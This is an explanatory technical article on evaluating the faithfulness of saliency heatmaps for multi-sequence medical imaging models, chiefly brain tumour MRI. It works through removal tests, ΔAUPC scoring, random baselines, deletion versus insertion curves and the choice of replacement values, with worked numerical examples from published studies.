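# Testing whether saliency maps are faithful to the model in multimodal medical imaging, by removing features in order of importance

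## Heatmaps, MRI sequences and what it means for a heatmap to be faithful

A saliency map, or heatmap, is an image that scores each pixel of a scan (or each voxel, the three-dimensional counterpart of a pixel) by its supposed importance to one prediction of a machine-learning model. Software usually overlays the scores on the scan as colours, with red for the highest. Most image models are deep neural networks, and people cannot tell from a network's millions of parameters why it classified one scan as "high-grade tumour" and not another, so developers offer radiologists heatmaps as a substitute explanation.

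A separate procedure computes the heatmap after the model has made its prediction, so the heatmap can misrepresent what the model used. One way to check is to blank out voxels in the heatmap's order of importance and measure how fast the model's performance falls. The check is harder when a scan consists of several images of the same anatomy, as a brain tumour MRI does, because the heatmap must correctly identify both which images the model used and which regions within them.

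### Four images of one tumour

An MRI scanner can image the same tissue in several ways, called sequences, which differ in how the scanner times its radio pulses. The machine-learning literature also calls each sequence a modality, and a scan made of several sequences "multi-modal". Gliomas, a type of primary brain tumour, are usually imaged with four sequences. *A systematic review of machine learning approaches for MRI-based brain tumor analysis* describes what each one is used for.

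T1 shows anatomy, bleeding and calcification. T1C is a T1 image taken after an injection of a gadolinium contrast agent. The agent leaks into tissue where the barrier between blood and brain has broken down, so the active part of the tumour appears bright while its dead core stays dark. T2 responds to water, so it shows the swelling (oedema) around the tumour and any tumour that has spread without taking up contrast. FLAIR is a modified T2 that suppresses the bright signal of the fluid in and around the brain. *Advanced Neuroimaging and Emerging Systemic Therapies in Glioblastoma* explains that this makes oedema, which is also bright on T2, easier to see.

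Radiologists read the four sequences together because a finding on one can mislead. *RANO 2.0*, an article on the criteria for judging whether a glioma is responding to treatment, describes a 72-year-old man scanned after surgery. T1C showed a bright spot beside the surgical cavity, where a radiologist would look for returning tumour. On FLAIR, the spot had a smooth outline that followed the folds of the brain, and a T1 image in another plane confirmed that it lay between them. The spot later vanished completely, which is consistent with a pocket of blood.

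Most heatmap methods came from work on ordinary photographs, where this problem does not arise. Much of what is known about heatmaps on multi-sequence scans goes back to three papers. In the workshop paper *One Map Does Not Fit All*, Jin, Li and Hamarneh (2021) asked whether sixteen common methods could pick out the features that matter in each sequence. The neurosurgeon they interviewed gave 90% of reading time to T1C and wanted a heatmap to show a similar priority. For *Evaluating Explainable AI on a Multi-Modal Medical Imaging Task*, Jin, Li and Hamarneh (2022) recruited six neurosurgeons and added a removal test. Jin, Li and colleagues (2022), including the neurosurgery researcher Mostafa Fatehi, followed with a longer article, *Guidelines and Evaluation of Clinical Explainable AI in Medical Image Analysis*, which added knee MRI and a survey of 30 neurosurgeons.

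### How a network combines the sequences

The commonest design stacks the sequences as input channels, much as a colour photograph stacks red, green and blue. The glioma network of Jin and colleagues takes in a block of 4 × 240 × 240 × 155 numbers, that is, four sequences of one brain volume. Its first convolutional layer slides small filters over the block, and each filter adds up what it finds in all four sequences:

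$$h_k(p) = \sigma\Big(b_k + \sum_{m=1}^{4}\sum_{\delta} w_{k,m}(\delta)\,x_m(p+\delta)\Big)$$

Here $x_m(p)$ is the intensity of sequence $m$ at voxel $p$, $w_{k,m}$ holds filter $k$'s weights for that sequence, $\delta$ runs over the filter's small neighbourhood, $b_k$ is a constant and $\sigma$ is a simple non-linear function. The filter combines the sequences into a single output with no index $m$, which is called input-level fusion. Suppose a filter covers a single voxel and gives T1C and FLAIR a weight of 0.5 each. An intensity of 2 on T1C and 0 on FLAIR produces a sum of 1, and so does 0 on T1C and 2 on FLAIR, so later layers can't recover from this filter's output which sequence the signal came from.

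In feature-level fusion, each image goes through its own branch of convolutional layers, and the network merges the branches in a later layer. For example, the knee network in the same article has one branch each for the coronal, sagittal and axial views. Everything a branch computes before the merge comes from a single image.

The difference matters most for Grad-CAM, probably the best-known heatmap method in radiology. Grad-CAM works from a deep layer of the network. Call that layer's feature maps $F^k$ and the model's score for the predicted class $y$. In the notation of Akter, Dalla Mura and colleagues (2026), in *Localization Gains from Explanation Regularization Should Not Be Interpreted as Faithfulness Gains*, lightly simplified, the method computes a weight for each feature map and then a weighted sum:

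$$\alpha_k = \frac{1}{Z}\sum_{p}\frac{\partial y}{\partial F^k_p}, \qquad g = \mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\sum_k \alpha_k F^k\Big)$$

$Z$ is the number of positions in the feature map, and ReLU sets negative values to zero. The result $g$ has a value for each position but no index for the sequence. A filter might respond to T1C alone, but Grad-CAM adds that filter's map to all the others. Stacked sequences therefore share one map, which Jin and colleagues copied four times to compare it with other methods. If the network relied on T1C and ignored T2, the Grad-CAM map would still be the same for both.

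### Three families of heatmap method

Gradient methods measure how much the output would change if a voxel changed slightly. If raising one T1C voxel by 0.01 raises the tumour score by 0.03, the gradient there is 3. Because the calculation runs back through the first layer to the input, every voxel of every sequence gets its own value. However, gradients can miss voxels that matter when the score saturates. Suppose the score equals a voxel's intensity up to 1 and then stays at 1. At an intensity of 2 the gradient is zero, although the voxel still contributes to the score. Integrated Gradients fixes this by averaging the gradient along a path from a blank baseline to the actual input, then multiplying by the change in intensity. In this example, the average gradient between 0 and 2 is 0.5, and multiplying by 2 gives the voxel a value of 1, which equals its contribution to the score.

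Activation methods, of which Grad-CAM is the one that recurs below, look at which internal features fired and where. Suppose one feature map responds to a tumour's rim and has a weight of 0.8, and another responds to the fluid-filled ventricles and has a weight of −0.3. Where the first fires at strength 2 the heatmap reads 1.6. Where only the second fires, the sum is negative and the heatmap reads zero. (Grad-CAM also uses gradients, and some papers file it under that heading.)

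Perturbation methods change part of the input and measure how the output changes. If covering one patch of FLAIR lowers the model's confidence from 0.90 to 0.60, the patch scores 0.30, and a patch whose removal lowers it to 0.89 scores 0.01. These methods need no access to the model's internals, but they have to run the model many times. On the glioma task, Jin and colleagues timed Grad-CAM at 0.7 seconds per heatmap and Shapley Value Sampling, a perturbation method, at about 37 minutes. Perturbation heatmaps are made by blanking out regions, which is the same operation that a removal test later uses to judge them.

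The table lists the sixteen methods that Jin and colleagues tested. Several of the methods estimate Shapley values. A feature's Shapley value is its average contribution over all combinations of the other features. The last column applies to stacked sequences, with the methods run as Jin and colleagues ran them.

| Method | What it computes | Separate map per sequence |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | Slope of the output at each voxel | Yes |
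| Input×Gradient | That slope times the voxel's value | Yes |
| SmoothGrad | Average gradient over noisy copies of the scan | Yes |
| Deconvolution | Gradient with a changed rule at each ReLU, passing back only positive signals | Yes |
| Guided Backpropagation | Gradient and Deconvolution rules combined | Yes |
| Integrated Gradients | Gradients accumulated from a baseline to the scan | Yes |
| DeepLIFT | Difference from a baseline, traced back in one pass | Yes |
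| Gradient SHAP | Shapley values approximated from expected gradients | Yes |
| Grad-CAM | Weighted sum of deep feature maps | No |
| Guided Grad-CAM | Guided Backpropagation times enlarged Grad-CAM | Yes |
| Occlusion | Change in output as a window slides over the scan | Yes |
| Feature Ablation | Change in output when one region becomes zero | Yes |
| Feature Permutation | Change in output when scans swap a region's values | No |
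| LIME | Simple model fitted to the outputs for many altered scans | Yes |
| Shapley Value Sampling | Shapley values estimated from sampled combinations | Yes |
| Kernel SHAP | Shapley values estimated with LIME's fitting procedure | No |

Newer image models are often transformers, which cut a scan into patches and compute "attention" weights between them. *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (Poolpol, Detjen and Petersen, 2026) compares heatmaps built from these weights with those from Grad-CAM and related methods on breast MRI. For a given scan, raw attention gives the same heatmap whichever diagnosis one asks about.

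### Faithfulness and plausibility

Faithfulness is the degree to which a heatmap reflects what the model used to reach its output. Under Poolpol and colleagues' strict definition, the map should identify all the regions that substantially influence the output, and no others. The article co-authored by Fatehi calls this property truthfulness. Plausibility is the degree to which the heatmap agrees with what a human expert thinks matters, and a heatmap can have either property without the other.

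Ideally, a heatmap has both properties. For example, a grading network relies on the bright rim of a glioma on T1C, and its heatmap highlights that rim on T1C and leaves the other sequences nearly blank.

A faithful map can also look wrong because the model is doing something wrong. Tinauer, Sackl and colleagues (2025), in *Skull-stripping induces shortcut learning in MRI-based Alzheimer’s disease classification*, trained networks to separate 990 T1 scans of Alzheimer's patients from 990 scans of healthy controls. They made heatmaps with Layer-wise Relevance Propagation, which traces the output score back through the layers to the voxels. The maps highlighted the outline of the brain, an edge created when software removed the skull from the image, rather than the tissue changes a neurologist would look for. The group then reduced the scans to pure black and white, which removes nearly all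 tissue texture, and retrained. Accuracy was 78–82%, against 82% with the full skull-stripped images. Because the networks were retrained, this shows that shape is enough for the task but not that the original networks ignored texture. Together with the heatmaps, though, it is good evidence that the implausible maps were faithful to the original networks.

The reverse case is a plausible map that is unfaithful. Wallis and Buvat (2022), in *Clever Hans effect found in a widely used brain tumour MRI dataset*, classified tumours with high accuracy using no information about the tumour. They attributed this to the radiologists' choice of two-dimensional slices, which hinted at the diagnosis. If a network relied on this hint but its heatmap highlighted the tumour, the map would be plausible but unfaithful. *Explainable artificial intelligence in medical imaging* (2026), a review for radiologists,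 calls this arguably the more worrying kind of divergence between plausibility and faithfulness, because the map looks exactly like a faithful one.

Finally, a heatmap may be neither, as when the network grades the glioma correctly from the tumour but the heatmap highlights scattered areas of healthy tissue. Jin and colleagues point out that doctors tend to assume the heatmap shows the model's real reasons, so they may reject a correct suggestion merely because the explanation method performed badly. The same assumption leads them to trust a wrong prediction that comes with a sensible-looking map.

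### Why an expert's outline cannot establish faithfulness

Many evaluations score a heatmap by its overlap with a radiologist's outline of the tumour. This measures plausibility. The radiologist marks the tumour without knowing what the network computed, so the outline would be the same for a network that used different evidence. A program that outlined tumours perfectly without consulting the classifier would get a perfect score. A poor score does not show that a heatmap is unfaithful either, since the model may be using a shortcut or a real sign of disease that experts have not yet noticed.

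Akter and colleagues show that the two properties can diverge in practice. They used 3,064 T1C slices from 233 patients, the dataset in which Wallis and Buvat had found the hidden hint. They trained one ordinary network and one with an extra objective that rewarded it when the Grad-CAM map of a flipped or cropped image matched the flipped or cropped map of the original. The extra objective made the maps look better. The share of heatmap score inside the radiologists' outlines rose from 11% to 18%, and the share of cases with the hottest pixel inside the outline rose from 27% to 36%.

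Faithfulness did not show the clear improvement seen with the outlines. When the group deleted pixels in order of importance, the area under the confidence curve rose from 0.36 to 0.41, which is worse, because confidence should fall quickly if the heatmap is good. When they restored pixels in the same order, the area rose from 0.73 to 0.78, which is better. A third score, based on removing whole regions, stayed at 0.57. These differences are about as large as the variation between test folds, and the study used one network design and one random seed, so the results don't establish that the extra training harmed faithfulness.

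An outline can provide some evidence about faithfulness when the experimenter has built the images and controls which features determine the diagnosis. With real patients, the tester doesn't know which features those are, and has to change the input and observe how the model responds.

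## Running the removal test and scoring its curve

The removal test blanks out a scan in the heatmap's order of importance and tracks the fall in performance. It began with photographs. In *Evaluating the Visualization of What a Deep Neural Network Has Learned*, Samek and colleagues (2017) used "pixel flipping", altering parts of an image in the heatmap's order and recording how fast the classifier's score dropped. In *RISE*, Petsiuk, Das and Saenko (2018) added the reverse operation, which gradually returns pixels to an empty or blurred image. They called this "insertion" and gradual removal "deletion". Jin and colleagues used deletion only, applied it to scans with several sequences and gave each heatmap its own random baseline.

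### From heatmap to removal curve

The procedure has six steps:

1. Clean the heatmap. Lower the top 1% of scores to a common cap, set negative scores to zero and rescale the rest to run from 0 to 1.
2. Rank the voxels of all sequences together in one list, highest score first.
3. Replace the top slice of the list, say the first 10%, with a fixed value. Jin and colleagues used zero for the brain scans and the image's mean for the knee scans.
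4. Run the model on the altered scans and compute its performance. The model keeps its original weights, although some variants of the test retrain it.
5. Repeat with the top 20%, 30% and so on until the whole scan is blank.
6. Plot performance against the fraction removed and measure the area under the curve.

The cap in step 1 keeps a few extreme voxels from pushing the other scores close to zero when the map is rescaled. Suppose a voxel scores 5 and the highest score in the map is 50. Rescaling turns the 5 into 0.1 without a cap, and into 0.5 with a cap of 10. This matters for displaying the map and adding up scores, but a removal test uses only the order of the scores, which rescaling doesn't change. The cap does change the order at the very top, because all the capped voxels tie. A glioma scan has about 35.7 million values across its four sequences, so about 357,000 of them (1%) tie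 for first place. Jin and colleagues also smoothed their heatmaps to make them easier to look at. Smoothing can change the ranking more widely, because a voxel with a score of zero gains some of the score of a high-scoring neighbour.

Step 2 matters most for multi-sequence scans. Suppose a network relies on the tumour's rim on T1C, but the heatmap scores the rim highest on T2 and lower on T1C. With a single list, the program removes the T2 rim first and accuracy barely changes, which rightly counts against the heatmap. If the program instead removed the top 10% of each sequence separately, it would remove both rims at once. Accuracy would then fall, and the heatmap would get a good score despite favouring the wrong sequence. Grad-CAM on stacked sequences has this problem with either ranking, because it gives each position the same score in all four sequences.

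### What dropping negative scores loses

Jin and colleagues set negative scores to zero because the sign means different things in different methods and because their pilot study suggested that users find negative values hard to interpret. In a heatmap based on Shapley values, a negative score marks evidence against the class in question. In a plain gradient map, it means only that raising the voxel's intensity would lower the output. A voxel with a gradient of −3 affects the output as strongly as one with +3, but once its score is set to zero, it ranks the same as a voxel in empty air.

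Suppose four voxels contribute +5, +2, 0 and −4 to the score for high-grade tumour. After cleaning, the last two tie at zero, and the program removes them in an arbitrary order. Removing the −4 voxel raises the score by 4, but removing the 0 voxel doesn't change it, so the late part of the curve depends partly on how the program breaks ties. A heatmap that correctly identified the opposing evidence also scores no better than one that missed it. Cleaning could leave the heatmap almost blank for a whole sequence, such as FLAIR, if that sequence mostly lowered the score for the predicted grade.

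Keeping the signs would rank the opposing evidence last, and removing it should raise the model's score again. Ranking by absolute value would put all influential voxels first, whether they raise or lower the score. Neither option is clearly right for all sixteen methods, but dropping the negative saliency scores means testing only the evidence in favour.

### ΔAUPC and its random baseline

Write $a_H(f)$ for the model's performance after removing a fraction $f$ of the voxels in the order of heatmap $H$. Jin and colleagues call the plot of $a_H$ the feature perturbation curve, and the area under it is

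$$\mathrm{AUPC}(H)=\int_0^1 a_H(f)\,df$$

A smaller area means a faster fall. To turn this into a score where higher is better, they subtract it from the area for a random order:

$$\Delta\mathrm{AUPC}(H)=\mathrm{AUPC}(H_b)-\mathrm{AUPC}(H)$$

Here $H_b$ is a copy of the same heatmap with its scores shuffled. Their earlier conference paper used the same kind of difference under the name diffAUC. A score of zero means the heatmap did no better than its shuffled copy, and a negative score means it did worse.

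Each heatmap needs its own shuffled copy because heatmaps differ in how much of the scan they highlight. Suppose one heatmap gives positive scores to 5% of the voxels and another to 60%. If the program removes every voxel above a threshold, the second heatmap can blank out far more of the scan, and performance may fall further for that reason alone. A shuffled copy contains exactly the same scores in different places, so it removes the same number of voxels at every threshold. (If the program removed an exact fraction at each step and broke ties at random, all heatmaps would have the same expected baseline and could share one.)

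A heatmap can beat this shuffled baseline just by separating the brain from the empty space around it. Brain scans often come with the skull already removed, which leaves a lot of empty space. Suppose the brain fills 20% of the volume and the empty space already has the replacement value. If a heatmap gave random positive scores to the brain and zero to everything else, the first 20% of removals would erase the entire brain. With the shuffled copy, they would erase only about a fifth of it. The heatmap would get a high ΔAUPC without containing any information about the tumour. Shuffling scores only among brain voxels would be a stricter comparison.

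Another difference can instead make ΔAUPC too low. Following a heatmap usually removes connected areas, while following a shuffled copy scatters holes over the whole scan. If the scattered holes themselves disrupt the network's predictions, the random curve falls too fast.

Any one shuffle could give an unusually high or low accuracy by chance, so Jin and colleagues repeated the random removal 15 times and plotted the baseline with a 95% confidence interval. Accuracy also changes in larger steps when the test set is small. With 50 patients, for instance, one changed prediction moves it by .02.

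Training five models addresses a different source of variation, the differences between networks. Two networks with similar accuracy can rely on different features, and a heatmap method may work well on one and badly on the other. Each model yields only one ΔAUPC per heatmap method, because the score is computed over the whole test set. In the conference paper, the five models came from five-fold cross-validation, so they had different training data and test patients. The later article kept the data fixed and changed only the random seed that sets a network's initial weights, so its reported spread shows how much the score varies between networks, but not how much it would vary with another group of patients.

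Testing a single heatmap method takes up to 880 model runs per patient, given eleven removal levels, 16 removal orders (one real and 15 shuffled), and five models.

### A worked curve

Suppose a model has an accuracy of .90 on intact scans, and the tester removes voxels in steps of 25%:

| Share of voxels removed | 0% | 25% | 50% | 75% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, heatmap order | .90 | .60 | .45 | .40 | .40 |
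| Accuracy, random order | .90 | .85 | .75 | .60 | .40 |

The trapezoid rule joins neighbouring points with straight lines and adds up the strips underneath. With equal steps, the first and last points count half:

$$\mathrm{AUPC}(H)=0.25\left(\tfrac{.90}{2}+.60+.45+.40+\tfrac{.40}{2}\right)=.525$$

$$\mathrm{AUPC}(H_b)=0.25\left(\tfrac{.90}{2}+.85+.75+.60+\tfrac{.40}{2}\right)=.7125$$

ΔAUPC is therefore .7125 − .525 = .1875. Averaged over the whole removal, accuracy was about 19 percentage points lower when features were removed in the heatmap's order than in a random order.

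The step size can distort the result. Suppose that removing features in the heatmap's order had lowered accuracy to .60 by 5%, and accuracy stayed there until 25%. The true area of the first strip would be .1575, but the trapezoid rule gives .1875 because it assumes a steady decline. This error would reduce ΔAUPC by .03. Such early drops are plausible because tumours are small. *From Classification to Clinical Trust* (Pagonis, Plomaritis and colleagues, 2026) used brain scans in which the average tumour took up about 1.8% of the volume. It measured confidence after masking 1, 2, 5, 10, 20, 30, 50, 70 and 100% of the voxels, so most of the measurements were near the start.

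Spacing the removal steps more closely makes the area under the curve more accurate but does not give the early part more weight. For example, suppose accuracy falls from .90 to .40 in a single drop, after 2% of the voxels are removed using one heatmap and after 10% using another. The first heatmap is far more precise, yet the areas differ by only .04. Averaging over only the first 30% of the removal increases the difference to .13.

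Stopping early is reasonable because a scan missing most of its voxels no longer resembles anything the model saw in training. But the cut-off is arbitrary and changes the score. In the worked example, the average gap between the curves is .1875 over the full range and about .147 over the first 30%. A shortened curve also doesn't show whether the voxels ranked lowest were unimportant. It seems best to fix the cut-off in advance and publish the full curve as well.

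### Deletion and insertion can disagree

With insertion, a good heatmap should make confidence rise quickly, so a larger area under the curve is better. Deletion and insertion often favour different heatmaps when the scan contains the same information twice.

Suppose a network detects a tumour whenever its rim is visible on either T1C or FLAIR, and the heatmap ranks the T1C rim first and the FLAIR rim much later. Deleting the T1C rim doesn't change the prediction, because the FLAIR rim is still there. Adding the T1C rim alone to a blank scan restores the prediction. The heatmap therefore scores poorly on deletion and extremely well on insertion. If the network needed both rims, the results would be reversed. MRI sequences show the same anatomy, so this kind of overlap is likely.

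Pagonis and colleagues show how much the choice can matter. They trained a 3D network on four-sequence MRI to distinguish gliomas from meningiomas, which grow from the membranes around the brain, and tested it on 450 patients. They computed Grad-CAM maps at three depths of the network. The fourth and deepest layer was too coarse, with only 4 × 4 × 4 positions, so they trained a decoder, a second network that reconstructs the scan from the first network's features, and computed a map through it. The table gives the areas under the confidence curves. The "better than random" columns give the differences from the random orders they also ran.

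| Heatmap | Deletion area | Better than random by | Insertion area | Better than random by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Layer 1 | .584 | .118 | .919 | .217 |
| Layer 2 | .616 | .087 | .851 | .148 |
| Layer 3 | .620 | .085 | .655 | −.048 |
| Layer 4 with decoder | .506 | .197 | .887 | .183 |

The decoder map does best on deletion and the Layer 1 map does best on insertion. The Layer 3 map beats random removal but does worse than random insertion, so reporting only deletion would have hidden a serious weakness. The decoder map's result is surprising because its gradients come from the reconstructed scan, not from the score for either tumour type. A high removal score shows that the highlighted places matter to the classifier, even if the method that found them never used the classifier's output. Because all these maps have one score per position, the test also cannot show which of the four sequences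 mattered.

The starting image can also create disagreement. In *Per-Lesion Mask-Supervised Attention for Multi-Label Diabetic Retinopathy Lesion Detection*, Alghamdi, Alsolami and Saleh (2026) trained a model to find four kinds of lesion in photographs of the retina and produce an attention map for each. They compared versions trained with and without an extra objective that pulled the maps onto the lesions. Over 20 steps, they replaced the highest-ranked pixels with the retina's mean colour, and in a separate test restored them to a heavily blurred photograph.

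Deletion scores were better with the extra objective for all four lesions. The area under the insertion curve was higher without it for hard exudates, and for haemorrhages in one of the two datasets. This is partly because hard exudates are bright deposits that stay visible after blurring, so the curve starts high. With the extra objective, the first 10% of restored pixels covered 82–94% of the lesion area, against 56–81% without it. Maps made without it also placed up to 24% of these pixels outside the retina. This makes those maps less plausible but not necessarily less faithful, since the model may well respond to those pixels.

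Comparing models that start with different levels of confidence requires a further correction. Alghamdi and colleagues also reported the deletion drop, which is the probability on the original image minus the deletion area. For insertion, they reported the gain, which is the insertion area minus the probability on the blurred image. Suppose one model starts at a probability of .95 and has a deletion area of .50, while another starts at .70 and has a deletion area of .40. The second model has the lower, and therefore better, area, but its drop is only .30, compared with .45 for the first.

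### Accuracy or confidence

Jin and colleagues measured accuracy over the test set for the glioma task. Accuracy is easy to interpret, but it changes only when a prediction flips. If removal lowers the model's confidence from .95 to .55 in every correctly classified patient, accuracy doesn't change. Measuring confidence captures this decline and gives a separate curve for each scan, so the tester can compare two heatmap methods patient by patient and see how much the results vary. However, the score then also depends on how high the model's confidence usually is, because confidence that starts lower has less room to fall.

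Some studies use the logit, which is the natural logarithm of the odds, $\ln(p/(1-p))$. It stretches the ends of the probability scale, so going from .50 to .90 adds about 2.2 and going from .90 to .99 adds another 2.4. Logits have no upper limit, so the areas can exceed 1. In the study by Zeng, Perti and colleagues (2025), in *LAYER*, the best method had an insertion area of 1.384, which can't be compared with the .919 from the brain tumour study.

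### Voxels, superpixels or anatomical regions

Removing single voxels tests the heatmap at its finest level, but it can leave ragged holes that no scanner would produce. The tester can instead remove superpixels, which are groups of neighbouring voxels with similar intensity. This suits methods such as Feature Ablation, which Jin and colleagues ran on superpixels drawn separately for each sequence. All the voxels in such a superpixel have the same score, so ranking them individually adds nothing. For a finer heatmap, grouping loses detail, and the tester has to decide whether to rank each group by its total or average score.

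Zeng and colleagues removed or restored anatomical regions. Their model predicted muscle-related back pain from two 3D ultrasound modalities, ordinary B-mode images and shear-wave images, which measure stiffness. Software divided each scan into six layers of tissue, from the skin down to the muscle, and the group removed or restored one layer at a time. The result is easy for a clinician to understand, but the curve has only six steps, and removing a thick muscle blanks out much more of the scan than removing a thin membrane.

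A tissue's size also affects its rank. In B-mode images, the deep fascial membrane had the highest total score and muscle the second highest. After the group divided the scores by volume, the skin ranked first and muscle last, so a removal test using this order would start with the skin.

The group compared its own layer scores with Grad-CAM, Integrated Gradients and SmoothGrad, and its own did best on both deletion (.839) and insertion (1.384). The comparison was not quite even, since theirs is a perturbation method and its scores come from the same blanking that the deletion test uses. (They also reported an "AUC-Δ" of .545. Despite the similar name, this is the insertion area minus the deletion area and involves no random baseline.)

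### Which patients to include

Many testers want to leave out cases where the model was unsure or wrong, since a muddled prediction may have no clear explanation. In one test, Pagonis and colleagues used only the 420 patients whom the network had classified correctly with a confidence above .9. They masked the top 10% of voxels and compared the fall in confidence with the average for five random masks. Confidence fell by .217 more with the decoder map than with random masking. The difference was .198 when they included all 450 patients, so the selection seems to have had little effect.

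For the 30 excluded patients, masking the highlighted voxels lowered confidence by .068 less than random masking did, and the other three maps also did worse than random. Thirty cases are too few for a firm conclusion, but half of them were confident errors, the cases where a doctor most needs a heatmap to be right. A test restricted to confident correct predictions can't detect this problem, and reporting both groups separately takes almost no extra work.

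Very small samples are a more basic weakness. In *A quantum-inspired cross-attention fusion network for multi-class eye disease classification*, Abinash and Krishnamoorthy (2026) ran deletion and insertion on 20 retinal photographs, five from each of four classes. For glaucoma, the deletion area was .331 with a standard deviation of .176. If that standard deviation is across images, the standard error with five images is about .08, so the average is only a rough estimate.

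### The blank scan limits the attainable score

In the same study, the insertion area for cataract (.618) was lower than the deletion area (.640), the opposite of what a good heatmap should produce. The network's confidence never went above .716 on the test set, so both areas are close to the maximum. Confidence in cataract must therefore have stayed high whether the photograph was mostly intact or mostly missing. A cataract makes a retinal photograph look hazy and low in contrast, and the network may respond to a damaged photograph in much the same way. If so, the result is weak evidence about the heatmap.

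The brain tumour study shows a similar pattern. With the decoder map, masking the top 10% of voxels lowered confidence in meningioma by .309 more than random masking did. Yet the area under the whole deletion curve, which reflects average confidence, was .845 for meningioma, against .236 for glioma. For the average to be that high after such a large early drop, confidence must have recovered as more of the scan was masked. The most likely explanation is that the network classifies a fully masked scan as meningioma, so the curves end high for meningioma patients and low for glioma patients, regardless of the heatmap.

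The same thing happens with accuracy. Once every voxel has the same fixed value, all patients have identical scans, so the model gives them all the same prediction and its accuracy equals the share of patients in that class. Suppose 80% of the test patients have high-grade tumours and accuracy on intact scans is .90. If the model classifies the blank scan as high-grade, the curve ends at .80, and even a perfect heatmap can improve the score by only about .10. If it classifies the blank scan as low-grade, the curve ends at .20, and a perfect heatmap can improve the score by about .70. The nominal range of ΔAUPC is −1 to 1 in both cases.

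Something like the second case seems to have happened in the glioma study. The five models had an average accuracy of about .89 on intact scans, so the area for random removal can hardly have been larger than that. The best heatmap methods had a ΔAUPC of .53, which means that accuracy averaged at most about .36 over their removal curves. In a two-class task, that is worse than guessing, so removal must have pushed the models towards the class that fewer patients had.

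For the knee task, Jin and colleagues instead measured the area under the ROC curve (AUC), which is the probability that the model gives a higher score to a randomly chosen patient with a torn meniscus than to one without. If all scans are identical, their scores tie and the AUC is .5, whatever the balance of classes. This value is approximate for the knee scans, because they ended at their mean intensity, which may differ slightly between patients. The models started at an AUC of .79, only .29 above .5. Random removal also lowers the AUC, so the highest attainable ΔAUPC is smaller than .29. If the random curve fell in a straight line from .79 to .5, its area would be .645, and a heatmap that brought the AUC to .5 immediately would get a ΔAUPC of only .645 − .5 = .145. The reported knee scores are all close to zero, which is poor even by this standard, but a score of .14, mediocre on the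 brain task, would have been nearly perfect here.

One can partly correct for this by dividing ΔAUPC by the largest value the heatmap could have reached without pushing performance below its end point:

$$\frac{\mathrm{AUPC}(H_b)-\mathrm{AUPC}(H)}{\mathrm{AUPC}(H_b)-a(1)}$$

Here $a(1)$ is the performance on the blank scan. In the worked example, the result is .1875 / (.7125 − .40) = .60, so the heatmap achieved 60% of what was possible. The ratio becomes unstable when the random curve stays close to its end point, and it can exceed 1 if performance dips below that point along the way. Scoring both tasks by AUC or by balanced accuracy (the average of the accuracies for each class) would at least make both curves end near .5. Without one of these adjustments, ΔAUPC can rank heatmap methods on one task, but the same value may mean something quite different on another.

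## Choosing what replaces the removed voxels

A network needs a number at every position in a scan, so a removal test has to replace each voxel it removes. The altered scan is out-of-distribution, meaning it is unlike any in the network's training data, and the network's output on it is hard to predict. If performance falls, it may be because the network lost evidence or because the scan is out-of-distribution.

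*A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* (Hooker, Erhan and colleagues, 2018) shows how large the second effect can be. A network that classified ordinary photographs with 76.68% accuracy fell to 0.5% when a random 90% of the pixels were replaced with the average colour. New networks trained on photographs altered in the same way reached 63.53%. The remaining pixels still held most of the information, so the original network had failed mainly because it had not been trained on such images.

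The experiment also shows how much information neighbouring pixels share. A voxel inside a tumour usually has almost the same intensity as the voxels around it, so removing it alone takes away very little information. Multi-sequence scans add a second kind of overlap, because the same position shows the same tissue in every sequence. If the tester blanks the bright rim of a glioma on T1C, FLAIR still shows where the tumour is.

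Performance falls too fast when the replacement values make the scan unrealistic, and too slowly when the remaining voxels carry some of the same information as the removed ones. Jin and colleagues acknowledge both problems. Their test assumes that features are independent, which is false for images, and researchers have not agreed on a replacement value that keeps a scan realistic without adding information.

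### Zero, mean, noise and blur

Zero is the simplest replacement value, but its meaning depends on how the software scales the intensities. On an unscaled scan, zero is black, like the air around the head. If the software has shifted each scan to an average of zero, then zero is a medium grey.

Replacing removed voxels with black can add false evidence inside a tumour. A glioma's dead core, a typical sign of a high-grade tumour, is also dark on T1C. If the tester blacks out the bright rim, the patch may resemble more dead tissue and make the network more confident that the tumour is high-grade. A heatmap that correctly ranked the rim first would then get a poor score.

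The mean of the sequence is a less extreme replacement, provided the tester excludes air when calculating it. If the brain fills 20% of the volume with an average intensity of 100 and the rest is air at 0, the mean of the whole volume is 20, far darker than the brain. Even the brain's mean of 100 produces a flat patch with a sharp border, which rarely occurs in real tissue, and the early layers of a convolutional network respond strongly to edges.

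On multi-sequence scans, the replacement value should also be equally typical of every sequence. If a value is normal for T2 but extreme for T1C, removing T1C voxels hurts the model's performance more, whatever those voxels contained. Heatmaps that favour T1C then score better even if they are no more faithful to the model. Jin and colleagues avoided this on the knee scans by using each image's mean.

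Replacing the removed voxels with noise avoids flat patches. The tester draws each value at random from a distribution with the sequence's mean and standard deviation, so the overall brightness and contrast stay about the same. However, neighbouring values are unrelated, and the network may respond to the speckle as if it were a texture. The result also varies from draw to draw, so the tester has to repeat the removal and average the results.

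Blur replaces each voxel with a weighted average of its surroundings. It creates no hard edges, but it removes only fine detail. An area of oedema several centimetres wide stays bright on FLAIR after a blur of a few millimetres, just as hard exudates stayed visible in the blurred retinal photographs of Alghamdi and colleagues. If the network relies on the oedema, the network's confidence barely changes, and a heatmap that correctly highlighted the oedema scores worse than it should.

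Many heatmap methods also use a replacement value, which can give them an advantage when the removal test uses the same one. Jin, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Generating post-hoc explanation from deep neural networks for multi-modal medical image analysis*, filled removed regions with zeros or random noise when they computed perturbation heatmaps. For Integrated Gradients, DeepLIFT and Gradient SHAP, they used an all-zero scan as the baseline. If the removal test also uses zeros, a heatmap can score well partly because it reflects the network's odd reactions to zeros. A doctor wants to know what the network used in the intact scan, so the test is worth repeating with a value that the heatmap method did not use.

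### Filling holes from the surrounding image

A more realistic replacement can come from the voxels next to the hole. Rong, Leemann and colleagues (2022), in *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods*, use noisy linear imputation, which sets each removed pixel to a weighted average of its neighbours:

$$\hat{x}_p=\sum_{q\in N(p)} w_{pq}\,\hat{x}_q$$

$N(p)$ is the set of pixels next to $p$, and the weights $w_{pq}$ add up to 1. Some neighbours may be missing too, so the program solves the equations for all removed pixels together. Suppose three pixels in a row are missing between intact values of 40 and 80. The solution is 50, 60 and 70, a smooth ramp. The program then adds a little noise to make the filled area harder to recognise by its smoothness.

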